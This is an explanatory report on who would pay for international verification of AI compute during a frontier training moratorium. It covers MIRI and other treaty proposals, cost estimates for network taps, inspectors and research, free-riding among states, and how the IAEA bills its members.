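# Paying for international AI compute verification during a training moratorium

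## What has to be paid for while AI training is halted

A moratorium on frontier AI training is an agreed, temporary halt by states to training AI models above a set computing threshold. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. To train one, thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of data, often for weeks, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train stronger ones, and money would be needed to check that they complied.

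*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards AI far more capable than humans as an extinction risk. Their ceiling is about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose to limit operations, which can be counted.

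As of December 2026, no such moratorium is in force. *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill before the US Congress that would ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until new safeguards exist. In September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had asked for weaker measures, namely mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

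Nobody has paid to verify an AI moratorium. The evidence on how to fund verification comes from arms control and regulated industries, and it applies imperfectly to this hypothetical case.

### Why compute is the thing to check

Compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Anyone can copy the other two ingredients of a model, data and algorithms, in seconds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for monitoring chips: frontier training needs huge numbers of them, large clusters are hard to hide, states can withhold chips more easily than ideas, inspectors can measure what a chip is capable of, and very few firms make them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

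According to Scher and colleagues, one H100, an AI chip sold by the American firm Nvidia, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that satellites can see. They also report that a cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in under three hours, while sixteen, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would need two years. Inspectors can therefore ignore hobbyists, but they must not lose track of a large site for even a few hours.

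The size of cluster worth monitoring shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If research continued at that pace, the size of cluster worth monitoring would also fall to a third each year, and inspectors would have more sites to check. The cost of verifying a halt therefore depends partly on how well the halt also restrains research, which is why MIRI's researchers want to restrict both training and research.

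### Why states want proof, at the start and at the end

Verification is how parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares the position of states without it to the prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals may both prefer a joint halt to a race, but each fears stopping while the other carries on in secret. If neither can see into the other's data centres, racing is the safer choice for both. Reliable checks remove that fear and make a joint halt possible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for the two countries that matter most, since each could commit with more confidence that the other was keeping its word.

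Governments would still need verification when a halt ends. Scher and colleagues would lift restrictions only after alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, had succeeded over a period of years, and only with strong controls on misuse. A government that suspected its rival of having trained in secret for two years would not know how far behind it was. It might refuse to reopen, or rush to reopen first. Their draft agreement also requires a state that withdraws to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, hand over its large clusters or permanently disable them. Inspectors would perhaps be busiest in the last year of a halt, when governments had begun to think of it as finished.

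### Three things to buy

While training is halted, money is needed for a monitoring network, an inspectorate and research into verification tools. Each needs money on a different schedule, so a funding arrangement that suits one can leave another underfunded.

Research has to be funded first because some of the tools do not yet exist. Harack and colleagues estimate that devices fitted outside the chips, for instance in networking equipment, might take as little as several months to design, build and install. A crash programme covering a few key data centres would take about a year, and a sturdier system one to three years. New functions inside the chips would take longer, because factories have to produce the new chips and data centres have to buy enough of them to matter. The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed about whether this kind of hardware is possible.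 Optimists estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists said it could not be done. Research money is most useful before the halt begins and becomes less useful each month after that, because a tool finished after a two-year moratorium ends cannot help verify it.

A monitoring network uses cameras, seals, power meters and network traffic sensors, connected by data links, to report on compute continuously without a visit. Most of the cost comes when technicians install it, followed by upkeep. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, runs a network of this kind with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. For AI, Scher and colleagues propose monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, then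 spending the rest of a two-year period finding the remaining clusters. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few buildings, so the early spending would cover most of them. Later spending would go toward finding small clusters, presumably at a higher cost per chip.

An inspectorate is a standing body of trained staff who visit sites and check records. Its costs are mostly salaries and travel, and they continue for as long as the rules are in force, so a single payment can't cover them. For example, under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate.

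The build-out is the period in which governments develop the tools, hire the inspectors and install the equipment. These can partly substitute for one another. Under the MIRI researchers' draft, operators must switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors or another approved method must confirm that the chips stay off. If research runs late, more money has to go to inspectors, and the owners of idle data centres bear some of the cost.

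### Who could pay, and why each would rather not

Money could come from four sources. Assessed contributions are payments that member states must make to an international body, with each state's share set by a formula. A levy is a compulsory charge on companies, such as AI developers, chipmakers or data-centre owners, with the proceeds reserved by law for a stated purpose. A national programme is verification work that a state funds and runs itself. Voluntary contributions are money, staff or equipment that a government or private donor chooses to give, often for a single purpose.

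All four face the problem of free riding, which means benefiting from something others pay for without paying one's share. Take a reference budget of 500 million US dollars a year for a two-year moratorium, a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic. Suppose three states, A, B and C, each value a verified halt at 400 million dollars a year. If they split the bill equally, each pays about 167 million a year and has a net benefit of about 233 million.

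In an example with three states, A, B and C, verification costs 500 million and the halt is worth 400 million to each state. If C stops paying, A and B can cover the cost at 250 million each, and they do, because each still comes out 150 million ahead. C gets the full 400 million benefit without paying. B may envy C, but if B stops too, A would have to pay 500 million for something worth 400 million, so it gives up and all three lose the halt. Two of the three would therefore pay if they had to, but each has a reason to hold back and hope the other two pay, and nobody hires inspectors while they wait.

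Cutting off service, the usual remedy when a customer does not pay, would also stop the inspections of C's own chips, and A and B want those inspections more than C does.

### Months against years

Arms control has always had to deal with reluctant payers, but a moratorium is unusual in how quickly it needs the money. MIRI's proposed agreement gives states 120 days from its entry into force to register every cluster above 16 H100s, and the largest sites need monitoring from the first day.

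A treaty would take too long to fund verification during a two-year moratorium. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks. It entered into force in 1994, and that gap alone was longer than the moratorium would last. Dues come later still, because the treaty must first bind its members, the members must adopt a budget, and national legislatures must vote the money.

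Earlier regimes eased this by building on existing institutions and research. The IAEA was more than a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it nuclear inspections to do. The nuclear test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it has built most of its monitoring network. Harack and colleagues add that technical work on verifying nuclear arms went on at significant scale for many years before the 1987 missile treaty used it. AI has no such agency to build on, and they describe its verification research as being in its infancy.

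### Money in the published proposals

Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe the machinery in some detail. Two of them have a clause about who pays for it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* was written by MIRI's researchers for the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article III sets up an agency and funds its regular budget from assessed contributions by all parties. The scale is derived from the United Nations' scale, with a floor and a ceiling that a 15-member Executive Council would set. States may add voluntary contributions for research on alignment and interpretability (the study of how models work inside), for test beds and for help to other members. That list does not include tools for checking chips, which come under Article VII. There, the agency leads research on verification and the parties "will support these efforts", with details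 left to an annex that nobody has written. Article III names no sum or due date and sets no penalty for late payment. A state in arrears would arguably be in breach, and Article XI lets the Council call for sanctions over a breach, but the drafters do not seem to have had unpaid dues in mind. A conference in which each party has one vote would vote on the budget, so states that would pay very little could outvote those that would pay most of it.

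Under Article III, paragraph 5 of the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, only members of the Executive Council pay assessed contributions, on a scale the Council decides. Its first members are the United States and China. Limiting contributions to Council members avoids free riding among 190 states, at least for the central budget, because most of them owe nothing. But the two initial payers are both indispensable, and because the Council adopts the budget by consensus, either government could cut off the central body's funding by declining to agree on a figure.

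That central body would be deliberately small. The parties themselves do much of the monitoring, and inspectors representing the United States and China must both be on site to approve any supervised training run. Much of the cost would therefore fall on national programmes, which the funding clause does not cover. Article VII, paragraph 6, repeats the promise that parties will support research, again with an annex to follow. An appendix urges governments to start chip-security research and pilot projects using satellite data now, but gives no amounts.

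Another appendix adds a cost outside the three items, which is getting chips into monitored buildings. Governments might buy the chips outright, subsidise electricity for owners who cooperate, and pay a reduced price for broken chips. With clusters of 100,000 chips involved, this could become expensive, and the funding clause does not mention it.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, does not specify who would pay for verification. Using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, they found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. They propose a new body modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with a global monitoring network as its first layer and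 site visits as its second. Their only financial figures compare the pay of inspectors and AI engineers, who earn several times more. Building the network first would also concentrate spending in the early months, when a new organisation has the least money.

Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution should exist. They treat states' spending on extra certainty as one of the things to negotiate, and they invite "any institution" to support the research. They do not specify who should pay in either their summary or their conclusion.

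The two remaining clauses, both from MIRI, take effect only once an agreement is in force and a council is sitting. But in Scher and colleagues' timetable, states prepare buildings to receive chips, install tamper-proof cameras and train staff before the agreement's first day. Their funding clause doesn't cover that work, so each state would have to pay for its own preparations, even though the treaty might still fail.

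## What verification would cost

Neither of MIRI's draft agreements puts a sum on verification, so anyone planning to fund it has to make their own estimate. What states already pay for inspectorates in other fields suggests a cost of 100 to 200 million dollars a year. Pricing each item a halt would need and adding them up gives anything from about 60 million to 31 billion dollars, mainly because AI data centres are so expensive that equipment worth even one per cent of a site's price is a large sum.

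### What states pay for similar bodies

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) groups 20 international organisations by function and uses their annual budgets to estimate what an AI body would cost in each group. A body that builds scientific consensus would need $5 million to $50 million a year. One that coordinates policy or enforces standards would need $50 million to $500 million, and one that manages systemic risks and crises would need $100 million to $1 billion. Joint research and sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries would each cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The budgets behind these estimates range from $10 million for the UN's climate science panel to $3 billion for the International Space Station.

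Verifying a halt is a form of standards enforcement, so the relevant cost range is 50 to 500 million. Curl calls existing budgets "imperfect proxies", and he doubts that money is the main obstacle. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan dominate the AI hardware supply chain, and he sees little reason for those countries to give a multilateral body much control over it.

Three arms control bodies fall inside that range. The dollar figures for the IAEA and the OPCW use an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro.

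| Body | What it checks | Annual budget | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, safeguards only (2026) | That states do not divert nuclear material to weapons | €172 million | about $198 million |
| CTBTO (2026) | That nobody tests nuclear weapons | $139.31 million | $139 million |
| OPCW | That states do not make or keep chemical weapons | €83 million | about $95 million |
| Curl's range for a body that enforces standards | | | $50–500 million |

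Together the three cost about $430 million a year, less than the reference budget of $500 million. Each is an imperfect guide to the cost of monitoring AI chips.

The IAEA's safeguards inspectors are the most common model in proposals for AI. Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 of their tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and found that many depend on measuring nuclear material, which doesn't help in a data centre. But nuclear facilities must also give the IAEA an itemised list of their nuclear material, and data-centre operators could submit a similar list of chips, servers and networking hardware. The IAEA draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year. Since 100,000 H100s could reach MIRI's proposed ceiling in under three hours, an AI inspectorate would need far more continuous monitoring, which would probably make it more expensive.

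The CTBTO has over 300 staff, according to its own description, *The Organization*. Its current budget mostly pays to run a network that is already largely built, so it leaves out most of the cost of construction. The CTBTO's stations can also detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away, whereas finding out if the chips in a data centre are answering customers' questions or training a new model takes equipment in the building, because no satellite can show this.

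The OPCW sends inspectors to chemical plants. Its largest task, watching states destroy their declared chemical weapons, ended in 2023. Visits alone would work less well for AI, because an operator can switch chips from permitted work to training as soon as the inspectors leave. AI specialists would also expect higher pay than chemical weapons inspectors.

### Adding up the parts

The cost of verifying a two-year halt can be written as:

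Cost = R + (N × u) + 2 × (S × v × d × c)

R is the cost of research, N is the number of chips in monitored sites, and u is the cost of monitoring equipment per chip. S is the number of sites, v the visits to each site per year, d the inspector-days per visit, and c the cost of one inspector-day. The inspection cost is multiplied by 2 because inspections continue for two years, while governments buy the equipment once.

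Published engineering estimates exist for u. The other inputs are assumptions, and some of them have better support than others.

The chip count N and the site count S are the least certain, because states do not register their AI chips with any international body. The low, middle and high cases use 10, 20 and 40 million chips, measured in H100 equivalents, and 100, 400 and 2,000 sites. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that only a small number of companies have the computing power for frontier work, which supports a site count in the hundreds. Data centre spending provides a check on the chip count. xAI's 200,000-chip Colossus 1 site cost about 9.3 billion dollars, or 46,500 dollars per chip with the building and network included. At that price, 20 million chips would represent 930 billion dollars of data centres. Curl reported in 2024 that technology companies planned to spend hundreds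 of billions on new ones, so the middle case is at least the right order of magnitude.

The formula leaves out the cost of looking for missing chips, which would fall largely on intelligence agencies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scheme by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which two countries move their chips into data centres open to each other's auditors. The group estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly from the size of the sites and manufacturers' sales records. With 20 million chips in the world, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 300,000, enough for three clusters that could each exceed the ceiling in an afternoon.

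### Research

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies), and states could start using them with little preparation. The other three need technology, namely security features inside the chips, network taps that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Of the eleven unsolved tasks the paper lists for these, four concern the chips, three the taps and four the sensors.

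Nobody has published a price for the whole list. The closest figure is tens of millions of dollars for verification hardware in chips, which optimists gave the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The low case assumes that governments fund only the three network tap tasks, at 13 million dollars each, for a total of about 40 million. In the middle case, they fund the seven tap and sensor tasks at 20 million each, for a total of 140 million. In the high case, they fund all eleven tasks at 50 million each, for a total of 550 million.

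These sums are large compared with what anyone has spent so far. The best estimate comes from Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, an August 2026 appeal to the British government. He estimates that less than 15 million pounds (about 20 million dollars at the exchange rate Curl used), and possibly only 5 to 10 million, has been spent to date on technical research into verification for international coordination. He counts fewer than a dozen projects and about 15 full-time engineers worldwide. His figure is a running total from all sources, so it does not separate government from foundation funding or show annual spending.

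Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield engineering company that works on verification, and he admits that he is "talking our own book", so he has a reason to make the field look small and a government grant look decisive. But other accounts also describe a small field. Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) describes "a small group of engineers", and *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a call for recruits, describes a research community short of talent and funding. The experiments are small too. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing, in which a red team paid by a government tries to defeat the checks.

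Private investors have begun to fund the field. Lucid closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). That is more than half of Milton's upper estimate for the whole field up to August. But Lucid's product gives business customers proof of where an AI model runs, so an unknown share of the money will go to work that would be no use to a treaty.

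Public spending on verification is hard to separate from broader AI budgets. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, runs on 15 million dollars a year and would need at least 84 million to do the work the government's AI plan assigns it. Both figures cover much more than verification. Philanthropists also pay for some of the work. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has recommended grants to groups building monitoring technology, which he thinks will be ready in one to two years.

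The middle case's 140 million dollars is about seven times everything spent so far, and it would be hard to spend quickly. At 464,000 dollars a year per researcher, which is what the CTBTO spends per staff member including equipment and buildings, the money would employ about 150 people for two years. Milton counts a tenth as many engineers.

### Equipment

The cheapest equipment to install is a set of network taps at the edge of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting one on every cable that carries information in or out. Each tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short string of digits that changes if any part of the data changes. The inspectors receive the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors can pick a hash and require the operator to feed the matching data into a secure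 cluster. The cluster checks that the work was what the operator had declared, so the inspectors never have to see the model or the customers' messages.

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, worked out the price in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. His calculation starts from a pod, a block of 256 H100s that costs about 10 million dollars. A pod running a chatbot produces about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes once packaged for sending, so the pod sends out less than one gigabit per second, which a cheap network card can handle. A site with 200,000 chips has just under 800 pods and sends out about 600 gigabits per second.

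Cankaya then allowed for a hundred times that much traffic, and the site would still need only about 150 programmable chips at 5,000 dollars each and 300 optical transceivers at 450 dollars each. The materials would cost 885,000 dollars, which is about 4.40 dollars per AI chip and roughly 0.01 per cent of what Colossus 1 cost. Installation and tamper-proofing would add to the price, but a site with less traffic would need far fewer devices. Similar hardware is already on sale because stock exchanges use it to keep exact records of trades, and the German exchange has disclosed that it runs dozens of these devices.

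Edge taps may not be enough by themselves, because an operator could get work past them by hiding instructions in the timing of messages or in unused fields of the data format. Cankaya calls the capacity of these hidden channels the most important unknown in judging whether the taps would be enough. His rough estimate is about a hundred bits per second, but nobody has yet tested it against real traffic.

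If that turns out to be too much, inspectors would need taps inside the data centre, where far more data moves. Cankaya estimates that taps between the chips and the storage system would cost 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the site. They would show which models and datasets the operator loads. Taps between the chips would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, depending on how far down the network they go.

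The cheapest of these, at about 0.2 per cent, sit on the links between pods. They matter for a training halt because random samples of the traffic there would reveal a large training run, which spreads its calculations over many pods that must keep exchanging results. They would miss a run that fits in a single pod. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya notes that one could complete an entire frontier training run on its own. Chips in the newest Nvidia racks communicate over copper wires, which cannot be tapped with simple optical splitters. Tapping those wires would require help from the manufacturers and at least a year before production could start.

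Sealing the building against hidden signals costs extra. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* describes a system that combines enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise hardware inspections, and estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 per cent of the price of the monitored cluster.

The three cases use these figures as follows:

- The low case has edge taps only, at 4.40 dollars per chip.
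- The middle case adds taps on the links between pods. At 0.2 per cent of 46,500 dollars they cost 93 dollars per chip, which brings the total to about 97 dollars.
- The high case adds storage taps at 0.5 per cent, chip-to-chip taps at 1.5 per cent and sealing at 1 per cent, for about 1,400 dollars per chip.

None of the cases includes the cost of new chips. Baker and colleagues warn that if states relied on security features inside chips, they might have to replace insecure chips. Replacing 20 million chips at the 2025 price of an H100 would cost over 600 billion dollars.

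The formula also leaves out the secure clusters on which inspectors re-run samples of an operator's work. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that both sides supply this computing power and compare results. Re-running one calculation in 10,000 would take about 2,000 chips for every 20 million monitored, at a cost of roughly 93 million dollars at Colossus prices. The cost would rise in proportion to the sampling rate.

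The middle case is less optimistic than *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. They wrote that the cost of developing monitoring hardware "is likely small" because engineers could adapt existing technology, but they warned that extra physical security could be expensive. Development is also the smaller part of the total cost.

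### Inspectors

MIRI's *Summary* of that paper says inspectors at a site would count the chips, look for tampering, audit security and set up cameras, all of which they could start almost immediately with current technology. The cases assume that each visit takes five people four days, or 20 inspector-days, with four, six and twelve visits a year.

The daily cost estimate starts from the CTBTO's budget, which comes to about 464,000 dollars per year for each of its 300 staff, or roughly 2,100 dollars per working day. If inspectors spend half their working days at sites and the rest travelling and writing reports, each day on site costs about 4,200 dollars. The low, middle and high cases use 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 dollars, and the high case allows for the higher pay of people who understand AI hardware.

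The middle case needs 48,000 inspector-days a year, or about 440 inspectors. Resident inspectors would cost much more. If each of the 400 sites had thirty, as the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk did, the inspectorate would need 12,000 people and about $5.6 billion a year.

### Three cases

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $40 million | $140 million | $550 million |
| Chips monitored | 10 million | 20 million | 40 million |
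| Equipment per chip | $4.40 | $97 | $1,400 |
| Equipment, total | $44 million | $1,940 million | $56,000 million |
| Sites | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Visits per site per year | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Inspector-days per visit | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost per inspector-day | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Inspection, two years | $32 million | $384 million | $5,760 million |
| **Total, two years** | **$116 million** | **$2,464 million** | **$62,310 million** |
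| **Average per year** | **$58 million** | **$1,232 million** | **$31,155 million** |

The high case is the cost if every input goes badly, and governments could not spend that much in two years. Cankaya doubts that factories could meet a treaty's timetable for making enough secure taps and, especially, enough of the optical switches needed to sample traffic inside data centres.

To see which input matters most, take the middle case and change one input at a time to its low or high value.

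| Input changed | Average per year at its low value | Average per year at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment per chip | $306 million | $14,262 million |
| Chips monitored | $747 million | $2,202 million |
| Sites | $1,088 million | $2,000 million |
| Research | $1,182 million | $1,437 million |
| Visits per site | $1,168 million | $1,424 million |
| Cost per inspector-day | $1,136 million | $1,328 million |

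The budget depends far more on the cost of equipment per chip than on anything else, and that cost depends on how far into the data centre the taps have to go. A better estimate of the hidden channels at the edge would improve the budget more than any survey of salaries or sites. The research would be cheap, and if it showed that edge taps were enough, the middle case would fall from 1.2 billion dollars a year to about 300 million, which is inside Curl's range.

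The next factor is the number of chips, which might keep rising during a moratorium because a ban on training would not necessarily stop companies from building data centres to run existing models. Each extra million chips would add $97 million to the cost in the middle case.

### Equipment or idle chips

Governments could avoid most of the equipment bill by ordering data centres to shut down. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause agreed today would probably involve shutdowns, since the verification tools are not ready to deploy. Inspectors and satellites would then check that the sites stayed off. With no taps to buy, the middle case would cost about 262 million dollars a year.

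The owners would pay instead, through lost income. In Cankaya's example, a pod that sells 50 billion tokens a day at 2 dollars per million earns 100,000 dollars a day. Equipping its 256 chips at the high case's price of 1,400 dollars each would cost about 358,000 dollars, which the pod would earn back in under four days. Few pods are busy enough to earn that much every day, but most owners would probably still rather pay for taps than leave their chips idle. The high case looks much less alarming as a cost to owners than to an international agency.

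Faulty taps would also cost owners money, because every message passes through the devices at the edge. If each of the 800 pods at a 200,000-chip site earned 100,000 dollars a day, the owner would lose more than 3 million dollars for every hour the site was offline, several times the price of the taps. Owners would want spare devices and a say in how technicians maintain them.

### What 500 million dollars a year would buy

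The reference budget of $500 million a year, or $1 billion in total, is more than eight times the low case and about 40 percent of the middle case. It is also at the top of Curl's range for a body that enforces standards, and about two and a half times what the IAEA spends on safeguards.

If the middle case's assumptions hold and the verification body pays for everything itself, research would take 140 million dollars and inspection 384 million, leaving 476 million for equipment. Edge taps for all 20 million chips would cost 88 million. The remaining 388 million would pay for taps between pods for about 4.2 million chips, or about a fifth of the total. At the average site size assumed here, that is about 83 of the 400 sites.

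The budget would therefore cover monitoring at the edge of every site but inside only some of them. Fitting the largest sites with deeper taps first would make sense, since they could exceed the ceiling fastest. For the rest, the parties would have to accept the risk of hidden channels, order the chips switched off, or make the owners pay for deeper taps.

An even 500 million dollars a year would also leave the body short in the first year, because equipment and research have to come first. That year it would need 476 million for equipment, 140 million for research and 192 million for inspection, a total of 808 million, which is 308 million more than its income. In the second year it would need only 192 million for inspection, leaving a surplus of 308 million. States would have to pay more in the first year or let the body borrow against its second-year income.

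## How the IAEA bills its members

An AI verification body that needs $500 million a year from governments must set each one's share. Under MIRI's treaty draft, it would do this by adjusting the United Nations' scale of dues, which is how the IAEA already bills its 180 members. The IAEA's formula is a useful model because the agency, as an AI body would, has had to deal with one member that is far richer than most of the others and many members that have little to inspect.

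### The 2026 bill, step by step

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025, GC(69)/15) sets out the Director General's proposed bill for 2026, which totals 439.0 million euros. Members pay part of it in dollars, which the agency converts at one dollar to one euro. The euro figures below use the same rate.

The IAEA first divides its budget in two because some members pay a reduced share of the safeguards part, which funds inspections. That part is 172.4 million euros. The remaining 266.6 million covers all other work, including nuclear safety.

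The next step uses each member's percentage on the UN scale, which the UN General Assembly sets for three years at a time and tries to match to each state's capacity to pay. The scale for 2025 to 2027 has a minimum of 0.001 per cent, a maximum of 0.01 per cent for least developed countries, and an overall maximum of 22 per cent, which only the United States pays. Other agencies use the same scale, including UNIDO, the UN's industrial development body, whose constitution limits any member to 25 per cent.

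The IAEA then raises the American share from 22 to 25 per cent and leaves the 21 smallest payers at 0.001 per cent each. Everyone else's percentage has to shrink so that the total comes to 100. The UN percentages of the IAEA's members add up to 99.965, so the agency multiplies the remaining shares by this coefficient:

(100 − 25 − 0.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) = 74.979 ÷ 77.944 = 0.96196

The IAEA describes the coefficient as compensation for differences in membership between the UN and the IAEA, but nearly all of the adjustment comes from the American share. If the United States paid 22 per cent, the coefficient would be 1.0004. The three extra percentage points cost the United States about 13 million euros a year and give almost every other member a discount of 3.8 per cent. A member's rate after the coefficient is applied is called its base rate.

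Each member pays its base rate on the non-safeguards part of the budget. Most members now pay their base rate on the safeguards part too, but 41 of the poorest pay 88 per cent of theirs. Thirty-two mostly wealthy states cover the difference by paying slightly more than their base rates.

Suppose one of those 32 states had a UN share of exactly 5 per cent, a little less than Germany's.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
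|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% × 0.96196 | 4.810% |
| Non-safeguards part | 4.810% × €266.55 million | €12.82 million |
| Safeguards part at the base rate | 4.810% × €172.42 million | €8.29 million |
| Safeguards part after covering the gap | €8.293 million × 1.00064 | €8.30 million |
| **Total** | | **€21.12 million** |

The extra charge in the fourth row is about 5,300 euros. The French edition of the same document, the IAEA's *Barème des quotes-parts pour les contributions des États Membres au budget ordinaire* (2025), lists every member's bill. The United States owes 109.8 million euros and China 84.5 million, together 44 per cent of the budget.

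### Why poorer members paid less for inspections

The reduced rate for safeguards is called shielding. It now costs the 32 states only about 71,000 euros in total, and Viet Nam's discount accounts for 32,000 of that. For decades, though, it was a large concession.

Special rules for safeguards costs go back at least to the IAEA's *Further Principles for the Assessment of Members' Contributions* (1971), a resolution that members adopted soon after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took force. They agreed to it on the understanding that nobody would cite it as a precedent, inside the IAEA or elsewhere. By 1995, according to the IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards*, a state paid half its base rate towards safeguards if its income per head was less than a third of the average among the 15 richest members, unless it was one of the ten largest payers. Under that rule, a qualifying state at 0.5 per cent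 on the UN scale would owe about 415,000 euros towards the 2026 safeguards budget instead of 829,000.

The 1995 text sets out who qualified for relief but doesn't argue for it. Relief was probably needed to get a large membership to accept a growing inspection bill. A poor country with no reactors gained some security from inspections, but it was paying for visits to other countries' power stations, and it had a vote in the conference that approved the budget. The arrangement later became harder to defend. In *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, a 2016 Harvard report, Findlay called the IAEA's funding system inequitable and out of step with changes in the nuclear industry since the agency's founding, and said that shielding had to end.

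IAEA members voted to end the system that shielded some states from paying the full base rate for safeguards. The IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000) set out a plan that sorted these states into four categories by income and raised their payments each year until they paid the rate in full.

| Category | Income per head, compared with the 15 richest members | Years allowed | Full rate reached |
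|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 20% | 7 | 2012 |
| 2 | 11% to 20% | 12 | 2019 |
| 3 | Less than 11% | 17 | 2024 |
| 4 | Least developed countries | 25 | 2032, at the current pace |

The increases were supposed to start in 2004, but began in 2006 for the first category and 2008 for the others. The fourth category started at half the base rate and gains two percentage points a year, so it reached 88 per cent in 2026.

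The resolution also froze the categories, so a state kept its original timetable even if it later grew rich. China was in the third category. Its discount shrank every year but did not end until 2024, when China was already one of the agency's largest payers. At its 2026 rate, half of China's safeguards bill would be 16.6 million euros.

Removing shielding will have taken 32 years from the vote to the last payment, so governments negotiating a two-year halt in AI training should assume that any discount they grant at the start will last the whole halt.

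### Budgets that may not grow

The 1995 rules also exempted shielded states from contributing to any increase in the safeguards budget beyond inflation, so the unshielded states had to pay for all real growth. The United States accounts for 39 per cent of the payments made by today's 32 unshielded states. At that share, it would have paid 3.9 million euros of every 10 million in real growth.

The large payers had good reason to resist increases and were already doing so. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) describes the Geneva Group, a set of mostly Western governments that has met since the 1960s to hold down the budgets of international organisations. In the 1980s the group began to press for "zero real growth", meaning budgets that rise only with inflation. It later moved to "zero nominal growth", under which the budget stays the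 same each year and inflation reduces what it buys. At 3 per cent inflation, five years of zero nominal growth would cut the safeguards budget's purchasing power by 14 per cent, to what 149 million euros buys now.

Meanwhile the agency's work has increased. Carlson and Tilemann point to more members and to difficult inspections in Iraq and Iran, and the agency has covered the shortfall with voluntary contributions. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's budget committee in May that repeated budgets with zero nominal growth were cuts in real terms and could not continue indefinitely without harming the agency's work. The EU also expected safeguards to need more money because the amount of nuclear material under inspection keeps rising. It nevertheless agreed to support the 2027 draft budget unchanged, for the sake of consensus.

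Two years of inflation would do little harm to an AI body, but its first budget could become a limit before anyone knew what the job cost. If tests showed that taps at the edge of a data centre were not enough, the body would need far more money within months, and would have to ask the same treasuries that have refused such requests for forty years. An AI agreement could avoid some of this by fixing in advance how the budget would rise, for instance with the number of chips monitored.

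### The reference budget on the UN scale

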